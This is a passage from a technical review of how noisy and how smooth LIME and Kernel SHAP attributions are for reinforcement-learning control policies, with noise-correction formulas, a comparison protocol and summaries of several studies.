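SHAP's low scores can't be due only to the fact that contributions follow the input while slopes don't, because DeepLIFT also reports contributions relative to a reference input and scored between 79 and 98 on the same networks. Coalition noise may account for part of the low scores on the four larger datasets. The white-wine data have only nine features, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate every coalition at its default budget, and a low score there would need another cause, such as a background that changed between explanations. The paper doesn't report repeated explanations of identical inputs, which would have shown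 how much of the disagreement was noise.

How SHAP fills in missing features can also affect its smoothness. *DynSHAP* (2026) adapts SHAP to predictions of survival over time and uses RIS to compare two versions. One fills in missing values from background data, as Kernel SHAP does, and the other predicts them from the known features by regression. The regression version was less stable on two of three datasets, with a median log RIS about three times as high. *DynSHAP* suggests that uncertainty in the fitted regressions may be the cause. For the robot arm, whose joint angles and distances are closely related, predicting missing features would avoid many impossible postures but could make the attributions less stable.

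## Measuring noise and smoothness along a trajectory

A controller passes through nearby states one after another, so its attributions form curves over time, one for each pair of state feature and action dimension. A jagged curve can come from the explanation method's random sampling, sensor noise, abrupt changes in the action, or real changes in what the policy relies on. More model calls reduce only the jumps from random sampling. A smoothness score reflects all four sources, so it is a poor measure of the method until one separates them.

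### Four causes of a jagged curve

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | LIME perturbs the state differently at each step | Explain the same logged state again with a new seed |
| Sensor noise | The cart stands still while its distance reading jitters | Hold the true state fixed and take new readings |
| Abrupt change in the action | The gripper's output swings from "open" to "closed" | Plot the action below the attributions |
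| Change in what the policy relies on | The arm grasps the lever and starts to pull | See whether LIME's slopes change as well as the SHAP values |

(LIME's default bins add jumps of their own, so the rest of this section assumes that binning is off.)

Re-running the explanation can't reveal sensor noise, because every run uses the same reading. The noisy distance sensor in the previous section gave the stationary cart's SHAP value a standard deviation of 0.10 newtons. If each reading has an independent error, the average squared change from one step to the next is 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 newtons squared, even though the cart isn't moving and the SHAP values are computed exactly. One can measure the effect of sensor noise by freezing the true state and drawing new readings in a simulator, or by recording a real machine at standstill.

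Test signals with a known shape also help show where a jump in the attributions comes from. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) calculates SHAP values at every time step for a policy that runs an industrial compressed-air system. The paper uses artificial sweeps of pressure and demand, and plots the attributions beside the signal. If the signal rises slowly and without noise, a sudden jump in an exact SHAP value must come from the policy.

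With a fixed background, any abrupt change in the action also changes the SHAP values abruptly, because of the sum rule. But SHAP values can also change while the action stays the same. Suppose the cart's distance falls from 3 to 2.5 centimetres and its velocity from 2 to 1 centimetres per second. The force 2x₁ − x₂ is 4 newtons both times, but the distance's contribution drops from 4 to 3 newtons and the velocity's rises from 0 to 1.

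The cart's policy follows the same rule in both states, and LIME's slopes stay at 2 and −1. A change in only the SHAP values may therefore just reflect new input values. If the slopes also change by more than their noise, the policy has started to respond differently to its inputs. A wide LIME neighbourhood can hide a brief change in the policy's response, so constant slopes don't rule one out.

### Measures of change between steps

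The simplest measure adds up the absolute changes. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022), in *TimeREISE*, call it Continuity and credit it to Abdul and colleagues. For one action dimension of a policy, it becomes

C = Σ_i Σ_t |φ_i(t+1) − φ_i(t)|

where φ_i(t) is the attribution of feature i at step t. Despite the name, a lower value means a smoother curve. If the lever angle's attributions over four steps are 0.30, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.31, the changes are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, and C is 0.09. The sum grows with the length of the recording, so trajectories of different lengths call for the mean per step, here 0.03.

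*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) measured the mean version for both methods on neural networks that classify time series, explaining 100 recordings per dataset with default settings.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Shapley Value Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 150 | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.077 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 546 | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| ECG5000 | 140 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.051 |
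| FaceDetection | 8,928 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.058 |
| FordA | 500 | 0.088 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 945 | 0.093 | 0.180 | 0.071 |

LIME's curves were smoother than Kernel SHAP's on all six datasets. But Shapley Value Sampling, which also estimates Shapley values but samples differently, produced smoother curves than LIME on three datasets and about equally smooth ones on two. So much of Kernel SHAP's roughness probably came from sampling too few coalitions of the hundreds or thousands of features, rather than from the Shapley values themselves.

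LIME's score on FaceDetection is so low that its fit may have set nearly all the coefficients to zero. When Mercier and colleagues slightly altered the input on the same dataset, LIME's explanations changed more than any other method's. A curve can therefore be very smooth over time within each explanation and still differ greatly between explanations of similar inputs.

These results don't transfer directly to controllers. The classifiers take a whole recording as input, so each reading at each time step is a separate feature, and the score compares neighbouring features within one explanation. A policy without memory gets a new explanation at each step, so the score compares the same feature across explanations.

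Sengupta and colleagues propose a temporal version of their stability score, called ERI-T, in which D is the average change between steps:

ERI-T = 1 / (1 + D), with D = (1/(T−1)) Σ_t d(E(t), E(t+1))

Here T is the number of steps, E(t) is the list of attributions at step t, and d is a distance between two such lists. A score of 1 means the attributions never change, so a method that returns the same numbers in every state gets a perfect score. For the four lever-angle values above, with the absolute difference as the distance, D is 0.03 and ERI-T is 0.97.

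The paper allows several distance measures and gives cosine distance as the one for ERI-T. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, which removes the units but can exaggerate tiny changes. If the cart's velocity is average and its distance from the target goes from 1.01 to 0.99 centimetres, the SHAP values go from (0.02, 0) to (−0.02, 0). The change is only 0.04 newtons, but the cosine distance is 2, the maximum. Relative Input Stability has a similar weakness near zero.

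Sengupta and colleagues also prove a lower limit on ERI-T, assuming that the distance between successive explanations is at most a constant times the change in the model's internal state. For a policy without memory, this is the change in its input. LIME violates the assumption when it draws new random samples at each step, because two explanations of an unchanged state still differ. Suppose the robot arm is at rest and each of its eight attributions has a run-to-run variance of 0.0020. With Euclidean distance, noise alone would make D about 0.17 and lower ERI-T from 1 to about 0.85.

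The paper's experiments don show whether LIME or Kernel SHAP is smoother, because they leave out LIME and their "SHAP" is DeepSHAP, an approximation that uses the network's internals. The results are also hard to interpret. On recordings of brain activity, human movement and electricity demand, DeepSHAP had a D of 0.012, 0.011 and 0.875, while random attributions had 0.004, 0.002 and 0.006. Random attributions should change a lot if they are redrawn at each step, so the baseline was probably either not redrawn or on a different scale. The paper also describes SHAP's curves for brain activity as noisier than those of Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, although SHAP's D in the table is about half as large.

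### Separating noise from signal

The noise correction for pairs of nearby states also works from one time step to the next. Let φ(t) be the attribution averaged over all possible seeds. A single run returns φ(t) + e(t), where the error e(t) averages zero and has variance s². The observed change between two steps is

[φ(t+1) − φ(t)] + [e(t+1) − e(t)]

When this is squared and averaged over seeds, the product of the two brackets vanishes because the errors average zero. If the two steps use independent seeds, the variances of their errors add up, which gives

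mean squared step = (true change)² + 2s²

Suppose the observed mean squared step is 0.0050 and repeated runs on the same states have a variance of 0.0020. Subtracting twice the variance leaves 0.0050 − 2 × 0.0020 = 0.0010, so noise accounts for 80 percent of the observed value. The typical change is √0.0010 ≈ 0.032 after this correction, compared with √0.0050 ≈ 0.071 before it.

The subtraction can reverse a comparison. If these figures belong to LIME, and Kernel SHAP covers every coalition with a fixed background and has a mean squared step of 0.0030, LIME's raw curve looks rougher. Without noise, LIME's value is 0.0010 and Kernel SHAP's is still 0.0030, so LIME is noisier but smoother. (Both sets of attributions must be on the same scale for this comparison.)

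The share of noise also depends on how often the controller acts. When a motion is smooth, halving the time between steps halves the true change and quarters its square. In the example, the squared true change falls from 0.0010 to 0.00025 while the noise stays at 0.0040, so noise makes up 94 percent of the total. Comparisons between policies should therefore use the same time between steps.

The subtraction often gives a negative number for a single step, so the result should be averaged over the whole trajectory before it is interpreted. The average should include the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bias it upwards. Even if s² is known exactly and the errors are normally distributed, the estimate of 0.0010 has a standard error of about 0.0008 with 100 steps and 0.00025 with 1,000.

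Explaining the trajectory twice with independent seeds also avoids the need to estimate s². At each step, the change in one run is multiplied by the change in the other, and the products are then averaged over the trajectory. The errors of the two runs are unrelated, so they cancel on average and leave the true squared change.

The remainder still includes sensor noise. If the noise-free attribution has variance r² across repeated readings of a fixed state, and each reading has an independent error, then sensor noise adds 2r² to the total. For the still cart, 2r² is 0.02 newtons squared, which accounts for all of the change in its SHAP values.

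### Reusing one seed at every step

Some of the noise disappears from the curve if every step uses the same seed. The errors at neighbouring steps are then similar, and if their correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

mean squared step = (true change)² + 2s²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the example's mean squared step falls from 0.0050 to 0.0014. Subtracting the full 2s² would give −0.0026, so the simple correction works only with independent seeds. Multiplying the changes from two runs works in both cases, as long as they use different seeds.

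Reusing a seed makes the error persist instead of removing it. With s² = 0.0020, the standard deviation of an attribution is about 0.045. If the true value is a steady 0.30, one seed might give a smooth curve near 0.26 and another a smooth curve near 0.34. If a second feature has a true value of 0.27, the two features may appear in the wrong order for the entire trajectory, without any jitter that would reveal the error.

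This effect was strong in Patel's experiment with binned ages. With a shared seed, LIME's feature rankings before and after binning had a median correlation of at least 0.986, compared with 0.944 between two runs on the same input with different seeds.

For Kernel SHAP, a fixed background has a similar effect. It can shift a whole curve, but for a linear policy like the cart's, the shift is the same at every step, so it cancels in the changes from one step to the next. Drawing 100 new background states at each step would give the distance attribution of a motionless cart a mean squared step of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 newtons squared, nine times as much as the sensor noise contributes.

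The seed must be reset before each explanation, because a random number generator seeded only at the start of a script continues from where it stopped. With the LIME library's default sampling, which centers on the average stored state, resetting the seed makes the perturbed states the same at every step, and only their weights change. A user who stores the policy's outputs for these states could explain a whole trajectory with about 5,000 model calls. The outputs can't be reused this way when the samples center on the explained state, because the samples move with it.

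The most informative design uses several random seeds and keeps each one fixed for the whole trajectory, which gives one attribution curve per seed. Each curve shows, with little jitter, how the attributions change along the trajectory, and the differences between curves at the same step show the run-to-run noise.

### A protocol for comparing the two methods

1. **Log the trajectories first.** Run the policy from many starting states and store exactly the inputs it receives, along with its actions and the times. In a simulator, store the true states too. Both methods then explain the same steps. Take the background data from separate trajectories, so that the explained states don't influence their own baseline.

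2. **Explain the deterministic action.** For a policy that samples from a normal distribution, this is the mean. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* proves that Shapley values are the only way to divide this mean among the features that satisfies four standard fairness axioms. Sampled actions would also affect the two methods unequally. If the sampling has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum rule puts an error of that size into the total of Kernel SHAP's attributions. LIME averages over 5,000 samples, so each slope would gain only about 0.0014 of noise with standardised features and similar weights.

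3. **Treat each action dimension separately.** A noisy gripper and a steady elbow would otherwise merge into one figure that describes neither.

4. **Put both methods on one scale.** Turn off LIME's bins and convert its slopes into contributions. To compare different action dimensions, divide by the summed absolute attributions, averaged over all trajectories for each method. Dividing by the total at each step can create changes of its own. If one attribution stays at 0.2 while another rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share of the first falls from 50 to 25 percent.

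5. **Match the model calls.** Give both methods the same number per state, since the budget alone can change which one is noisier.

6. **Repeat the runs.** Use at least five seeds per trajectory, and report the run-to-run variance and the noise-free change as separate results. Kernel SHAP needs no repeats with a fixed background if it covers every coalition.

7. **Vary the settings.** Try LIME kernel widths from well below to well above the default, keeping each width fixed along a trajectory. For Kernel SHAP, try backgrounds of different sizes and from different phases of the task. If the smoother method changes with the settings, report at which settings this happens.

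8. **Report the spread across trajectories.** Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so 20 trajectories of 1,000 steps are much closer to 20 independent observations than to 20,000. Patel handled a similar problem by resampling whole people 2,000 times, with all their repeated explanations, to calculate confidence intervals. For a controller, one would resample whole trajectories. Since both methods explain the same trajectories, one can also take the difference between them on each trajectory and test whether it is consistently positive or negative.

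### Smoothing the curves afterwards

Another way to get a smoother curve is to average the attributions over neighbouring time steps. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, do this for a neural network that recognises falls from the positions of 25 body joints. Their method, T-SHAP, replaces each SHAP value with

φ̃_i(t) = average of φ_i(t−w), …, φ_i(t+w)

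They chose w = 2, which averages five frames. They also tried an exponential average, α·φ_i(t) + (1−α)·φ̃_i(t−1), which uses only the current and past frames and gives older ones less weight.

Averaging improves a smoothness score more than it improves the attributions. If the errors at different steps are independent, a five-step average divides the noise variance by 5. Two neighbouring averages share four of their five values, so their difference is a fifth of the difference between the two values they don't share, and the noise in the mean squared step falls by a factor of 25. The table shows the effect for a run-to-run variance of 0.0020, with α = 1/3 chosen to give the same noise variance as the five-step average.

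| Quantity | No smoothing | Five-step average | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Noise in the mean squared step | 0.0040 | 0.00016 | 0.00027 |
| Peak left by a one-step event of height 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Share of a lasting jump shown at the step where it happens | 100% | 60% | 33% |

A brief event can therefore lose most of its height. If a controller's attribution switches between −0.5 and +0.5 at every step, the five-step average switches between −0.1 and +0.1, and a reader may not notice that the controller is chattering.

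Averaging also changes the timing. Because T-SHAP's window includes future frames, the curve starts to change two frames before the event itself. A live display would have to wait for those frames, a delay of 40 milliseconds at 50 frames per second. The exponential average uses no future frames but lags, reaching 80 percent of a lasting jump only at the fourth step. Saleh and Tabatabaei acknowledge that a larger window can hide short events, and chose w = 2 over w = 3 for this reason.

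Smoothed SHAP values also no longer add up to the current action minus the average action, because they explain a five-step average of the action rather than the action the controller took. If the action jumps from 0 to 1 and the average action is 0, the smoothed values sum to 0.6 instead of 1 at the moment of the jump.

Saleh and Tabatabaei define a measure of temporal variance, the mean squared step summed over all features, but report the results only as "medium" stability for SHAP and "high" for T-SHAP. They also removed the features with the highest attributions and measured how much the network's confidence fell. T-SHAP scored 0.91 and ordinary SHAP 0.89, where higher is better. However, a three-frame average scored 0.85, lower than no smoothing, so the evidence that smoothing helps is weak.

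Uneven averaging can make some parts of an attribution curve look rougher than others. *XGuardian* (2026), which detects cheating in shooter games from players' movements, computes SHAP values for overlapping time windows and averages the values at each time step. Steps in the middle receive two to six sets of values, while the first and last receive only one. If the sets have independent noise, the ends of the curve will look rougher even when the model behaves the same way throughout.

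Averaging repeated runs at the same step is safer than averaging over time. Averaging five runs with independent seeds also divides the noise variance by 5, without blurring or shifting events, but it requires five times as many model calls. Smoothing over time requires no extra model calls, but it barely reduces the error that persists through the whole trajectory when a seed is reused. Anyone who smooths the curves should use the same window for both methods and calculate the noise from the unsmoothed values.

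## What studies of control policies have found

Very few studies compare LIME and Kernel SHAP on policies with continuous actions. The most detailed measurements of these policies cover only Kernel SHAP, and a benchmark that includes both LIME and SHAP uses only discrete actions, such as choosing which engine to fire. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run both methods repeatedly on the same states of a policy with continuous actions, as Patel did for a classifier.

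Saulières lists studies that apply Kernel SHAP to controllers for traffic lights and an automatic crane, and LIME to controllers for heating and ventilation, with SHAP the more common choice. Most studies of this kind use attributions to interpret a policy without testing how reliable the attributions are. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) names five earlier SHAP studies in reinforcement learning and robotics, and describes only one as investigating SHAP's reliability. According to *ReShap*, earlier explanations of policies either don't yield a globally interpretable policy or lack a systematic evaluation.

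### Kernel SHAP's error on six continuous tasks

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured how much Kernel SHAP's attributions depend on the background data. They trained one policy for each of six simulated tasks: a lunar lander with continuous thrust, and five robots that swim, hop, walk or run.

They recorded ten episodes per task, which gave 10,000 states for each robot and about 1,700 for the lander. They then reduced these to a background of 1 to 1,000 states, either by choosing states at random or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps each group's centre. They used each background to explain the same 1,000 states from other episodes.

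Engelhardt and colleagues treated the attributions from 1,000 background states as the truth and calculated the root-mean-square error of those from smaller backgrounds. Before doing so, they divided each attribution by the standard deviation of its action dimension, so that strong and weak motors counted equally. They repeated every run five times and found that the error closely followed a power law:

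error ≈ c · B^(−p)

where B is the number of background states. An exponent p of 0.5 means that four times as many states halve the error. The errors in the table come from their fitted curves and are in standard deviations of the action.

| Task | State features | p, random states | p, cluster centres | Error, 5 random states | Error, 100 random states | Error, 100 cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
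| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With random background states, the exponents are all close to 0.5, the value expected for independent states. With clustering, the error fell faster as the background size increased on every task except the ant. On the ant, clustering gave a smaller error than random states at every background size in the fit, but the error fell no faster.

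The exponents also suggest that some of the error came from sampling coalitions. They are above 0.5 for the three tasks with up to eleven features, where Kernel SHAP can cover every coalition at its default budget, and below 0.5 for the three larger tasks. More background states don't reduce coalition noise, so this noise would flatten the curve for the larger tasks. But the differences are small for random states, and clustering may work less well when states have many features.

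The advantage of clustering seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that cluster centres made attributions on loan data much less accurate. Both results are plausible. If a policy is nearly linear within each cluster, its output at the centre is close to its average output over the cluster. This isn't true of a classifier whose output bends sharply within a cluster.

### Whether five background states are enough

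Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that five background states should be sufficient, because with five or more the error was well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values on all six tasks. In plots of SHAP values against feature values, only the results obtained with a single background state looked clearly different.

This test is reasonable for finding the features that dominate a policy overall, but weak for individual attributions. In the lunar lander, the most important feature has an average absolute attribution of about 0.5, so a typical error of 0.23 is nearly half as large. Many other features have attributions smaller than that error, so ranking them in a particular state requires a larger background.

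The study's five repeats don't provide a noise floor for individual attributions. The error bars are very small, but they show how much the root-mean-square error varied between repeats. That error averages over 1,000 states, all features and all action dimensions, so it can stay almost constant while individual attributions change.

The fitted curves still give an estimate of the noise. With B randomly chosen background states, the error is roughly the standard deviation of an attribution across backgrounds. For the half-cheetah with 100 background states, this error is 0.024 standard deviations of the action, so two runs with independent backgrounds would typically differ by √2 × 0.024 = 0.034 standard deviations.

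Computing time limits how far the error can fall in practice. Explaining 1,000 states took several hours for the larger robots, while clustering took at most tens of seconds, so using cluster centres can reduce the error on tasks like these with little extra computing time. For the swimmer, 100 centres had about a ninth of the error of 100 random states. At the usual square-root rate, matching that error would take about 80 times as many random states.

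### A sharp jump that follows the action

Engelhardt and colleagues also plotted SHAP values over about 70 time steps, or roughly two strokes, of the swimmer, a chain of three links driven by two rotors. The sideways velocity of the swimmer's tip has a large SHAP value for the first rotor and one near zero for the second. The value for the first rotor falls steeply around step 10 and rises steeply around step 25.

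The velocity's SHAP value switches between large values of opposite sign when the rotor's action itself jumps. Under the sum rule, the SHAP value of a feature with a large contribution tends to jump with the action. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the velocity suddenly starts pushing the rotor strongly in the other direction. They conclude only that the velocity makes a large contribution with the same sign as the action.

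Such jumps will make Kernel SHAP look less smooth on any score that adds up changes between time steps. The study did not include LIME, so it doesn't show whether LIME's slopes would have been steadier during the same strokes.

### Hiding one feature from the policy

A separate experiment tested whether features with large SHAP values matter for how well the policy performs. Engelhardt and colleagues first calculated each feature's importance from SHAP values computed with 1,000 background states. For each action dimension, they averaged the feature's absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states and divided the result by the standard deviation of that action. They then averaged over the action dimensions.

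They then ran the policy for 100 episodes, hiding one feature by replacing its value with its average at every time step. They measured the return, which is the total reward in an episode. If features rated as more important matter more for performance, hiding them should lower the return more, so the correlation between importance and return should be negative.

| Task | Correlation of importance with return | Share of variation in return explained |
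|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | −0.557 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | −0.036 | 0.1% |

The hopper is the exception because hiding any of its eleven features lowered the return drastically, and no measure of importance could correlate strongly with returns that are all similarly low. Noise probably doesn't explain the weak correlation, because Kernel SHAP needn't sample coalitions for eleven features, the background dataset was large, and the importances were averaged over 1,000 states.

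A better explanation is that the SHAP values measure how much a feature changes the torque, while the test measures the return, which also depends on what that torque does to the robot. A small correction can keep a one-legged robot from falling, which would end the episode. In videos of the other tasks, Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding a feature with low importance caused a very low return mainly when the robot fell over or left the range of permitted states.

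When the hopper was retrained without each feature in turn, most of the new policies reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original policy with all features. The exceptions were the policies trained without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. Most features are therefore replaceable for the task, although the original policy relied on all of them.

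Two further results show why hiding one feature can be misleading. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid several features that mattered little individually, performance often collapsed, presumably because the features had been substituting for each other. And when they hid the angle of the swimmer's tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, which an average return doesn't show. The policy could still see the tip's angular velocity, but that velocity is zero at both ends of a stroke, so it didn't reveal which side the tip was on.

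### LIME and SHAP on discrete actions

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared LIME with several versions of SHAP on policies for six games. They tested LIME on the four games whose states are lists of numbers rather than images. None of the six games has continuous actions. Their lunar lander chooses among four actions, whereas the one Engelhardt and colleagues studied sets two thrusts.

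The benchmark doesn't include Kernel SHAP either. Its main SHAP method, TabularSHAP, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy, then calculates SHAP values for the trees with TreeSHAP, a fast method. The attributions therefore describe the imitation, and they have no noise from sampling coalitions. But the trees' output changes in steps, so the attributions can jump where the original network's output is smooth.

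Xiong and colleagues measured stability by Relative Input Stability (RIS), where lower is better. They measured fidelity with two tests. The masking test set features to zero and checked how often the policy still chose the same action. The nudging test added a little random noise to features and measured the change in the policy's output. If an explanation is good, changing the features it marks as important should have a large effect in both tests, and changing those it marks as unimportant should have a small effect. Each cell gives TabularSHAP's score, then LIME's.

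| Measure | Basketball game (520 features) | Lunar lander (8) | Cart-pole (4) | Flappy Bird (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIS (lower is better) | 1.02 / 1.90 | 2.65 / 2.87 | 30.7 / 34.1 | 11.4 / 14.7 |
| Same action, important features masked (lower is better) | 0.214 / 0.215 | 0.116 / 0.323 | 0.134 / 0.613 | 0.331 / 0.559 |
| Same action, unimportant features masked (higher is better) | 0.894 / 0.779 | 0.693 / 0.472 | 0.960 / 0.564 | 0.566 / 0.511 |
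| Change in output, important features nudged (higher is better) | 0.905 / 0.954 | 5.26 / 6.18 | 0.452 / 0.646 | 3.019 / 3.017 |
| Change in output, unimportant features nudged (lower is better) | 0.662 / 0.274 | 4.90 / 3.76 | 0.522 / 0.329 | 1.69 / 2.04 |

LIME was less stable than TabularSHAP on all four games, though by only 8 percent on the lunar lander. On that game, LIME was more stable than GradientSHAP, which uses the network's gradients and scored 3.13. The tables give no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise. Run-to-run noise, which TreeSHAP does not have, may also have raised LIME's RIS.

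TabularSHAP had better fidelity in every masking comparison, but LIME did better in the nudging test on three of the four games. This may be because setting a feature to zero is often a large change, which is closer to what a contribution measures, while a small nudge is closer to what a slope measures. That explanation is only partial, because the study used LIME's default settings, which sort features into bins and don't return slopes. Xiong and colleagues instead suggest that LIME does well at nudging because it explains the same action that the test measures.

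These scores give little guidance on LIME and Kernel SHAP for a continuous controller. But they show that differences in stability can be small on a policy with eight features, and that a method can outperform others on one fidelity test but not on another for the same policy.

### Shapley values that a network learns to predict

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to take in a state and output its Shapley values directly. Their method, FastSVERL, fits one network to coalitions from many states at once, whereas Kernel SHAP fits a separate regression for each state.

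They checked the method on a small code-breaking game with eight features and 53 states, for which they could calculate the exact Shapley values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error below 0.1 in the units of the quantity explained. Training also converged reliably on larger versions with 24 to 36 features, but exact values were unavailable, so those results don't show how accurate the attributions were.

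After training, a learned explainer returns the same attributions every time it receives the same state, so re-running it gives a noise floor of zero. Explainers trained with different seeds can still disagree, so a fair comparison with LIME or Kernel SHAP would have to retrain the explainer several times. Its attributions may also look smooth between states because a single network produces them all, even if the exact Shapley values are less smooth.

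FastSVERL has a further source of error while the policy is still learning, because the explainer can fall behind the policy. Beechey and Şimşek updated both together and found that the error rose sharply during large policy changes when the explainer received only one or two updates per policy update. With ten or fifty updates, the error stayed fairly low. They tested only discrete actions and expect the method to extend to continuous ones, but they regard continuous states as harder because stored experience covers them only sparsely.

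Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) work with continuous control tasks, including a pendulum and a four-legged ant, in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They use SHAP values during training to give more weight to the state features that matter most. These values explain the predicted return, not the action, so they aren't attributions of the policy's torques.

Li and colleagues report that performance was highly stable under noise. When they added noise with a variance of 0.01 to the pendulum's state, the average return of one version with SHAP weighting fell from −139.8 to −153.4, where values closer to zero are better. Without SHAP weighting, it fell from −719.0 to −784.7. These results don't show how much the attributions changed under the same noise. Li and colleagues point out that noisy attributions would matter more in this design than in an ordinary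 explanation, because they feed into the policy updates and can make learning unstable.

### Compressors and radar

The compressed-air study, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, comes closest to comparing slopes with contributions on an industrial controller. It calculated SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 background states, and the policy's average absolute gradient over 800 states. Unbinned LIME approximates the policy's gradient when the policy is smooth and LIME's neighbourhood is narrow.

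SHAP and gradients generally ranked air pressure first and the next demand forecast second. They disagreed in a system with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above the next forecast, while gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. Because gradients measure slopes while SHAP measures contributions, their rankings can differ even without noise.

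The study also reports that the SHAP values of the compressor levels look noisier than those of pressure and demand when plotted against the feature's value. This scatter may not come from random sampling. The plotted system has only five state features, so Kernel SHAP with a fixed background would give the same values on every run. If the study used that method, the scatter must come from interactions, which make the effect of one compressor's level depend on the pressure, the forecast and the other compressors.

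The SHAP values explain the sum of all the compressor commands, which also makes the results harder to compare with those for individual motors. If low pressure raised one command by 0.3 and lowered another by 0.3, its SHAP value would be zero, even though it changed both commands. Noise in the separate attributions could cancel in the same way.

*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) tested LIME's fidelity to a policy that divides a radar's time between tasks. In each time slot, the study fitted a LIME model to the policy, let that model choose the action, and recorded the result. The original policy performed best most often, followed by a LIME variant that includes a deep-learning step, and then by ordinary LIME. The variant took longer to run.

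This test is useful because it measures how LIME's errors affect the system. But it doesn't distinguish errors that occur because a linear model can't reproduce the policy from errors caused by poor random samples. Fitting several LIME models to the same state would separate the two. The study also has no SHAP results for comparison.

### Aircraft and ships

An adaptive controller's attributions can also change over time because its policy changes as it operates. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (Van Zijl, 2022) studied such a controller in a simulation of a Cessna Citation aircraft. Van Zijl first used an algorithm to find periods in which the network's weights were nearly constant, then used SHAP to explain the policy within each period. Without the first step, a change in the attributions could reflect a new flight condition,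 a new policy or both.

Van Zijl found that the relation between a feature and its SHAP value was often nearly linear, and used the slope to track how the controller adapted. In one simulation, the ailerons became 25 percent less effective after 67 seconds, and Van Zijl tracked the slopes before and after the failure. For a linear policy, these slopes are the same as the ones LIME estimates without binning. The thesis reviews LIME but computes only SHAP values, so it doesn't show which method would have tracked the adaptation with less noise.

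*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), a master's thesis, applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to a continuous policy. The policy receives nine state features and sets five values that control a ship's three thrusters. The abstract reports that the methods gave insight into how each feature affects each control action, but gives no figures for noise or smoothness.

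A policy of this size would suit a repeated comparison of LIME and Kernel SHAP. With nine features and 100 fixed background states, Kernel SHAP can cover every coalition in 51,000 model calls per explained state, so only LIME would need repeated runs, with the same number of calls.

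## Whether a smoother attribution is a more faithful one

An explainer that returns the same attributions for every state has a noise floor of zero, a Lipschitz ratio of zero and an ERI-T score of 1, but its output contains no information about any particular decision. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that such a constant explanation gets the best possible score for sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation within a given distance of the input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes constant explanations as the result of naively minimising sensitivity.

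Attributions that are the same at every state can be correct. For the cart's linear policy, a = 2x₁ − x₂, unbinned LIME always returns slopes of 2 and −1, which match the policy's coefficients. An explainer that always returned 7 and 7 would be just as smooth, but wrong. Distinguishing the two requires a fidelity test, which compares the explanation with what the policy computes.

An explanation that changes on every run is also unreliable. If the lever angle's attribution is 0.30 in one run and −0.10 in the next, at most one is right. The average of many runs may be accurate, but most users see only one run.

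### Three tests of fidelity

LIME's usual measure of fit is the weighted local R²:

R² = 1 − Σ w(a − g)² / Σ w(a − ā)²

The sums run over the perturbed states, w is a sample's weight, a is the policy's action, g is the linear model's prediction and ā is the weighted average action. A value of 1 means the linear model reproduces the policy exactly on these samples, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME as minimising the weighted error in the numerator, so R² measures how well LIME meets its own objective.

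A simple model can fit well on average but poorly at the explained state. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on two features and fitted simple models around 50 points on its decision boundary. Their squared disagreement with the network averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 sampling standard deviations of the explained point. Only 4.3 percent of the samples lay that close. With eight features, about one sample in six million would, so R² would contain almost no information about the fit near the explained state.

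R² also leaves room for different attributions. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest with LIME's regression, using samples from nearby real records. Shuffling some or all of the columns changed the top feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when Burger merely drew a new sample. The error on separate test records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. (Patel likewise found that LIME's local R² barely moved when ages were binned.)

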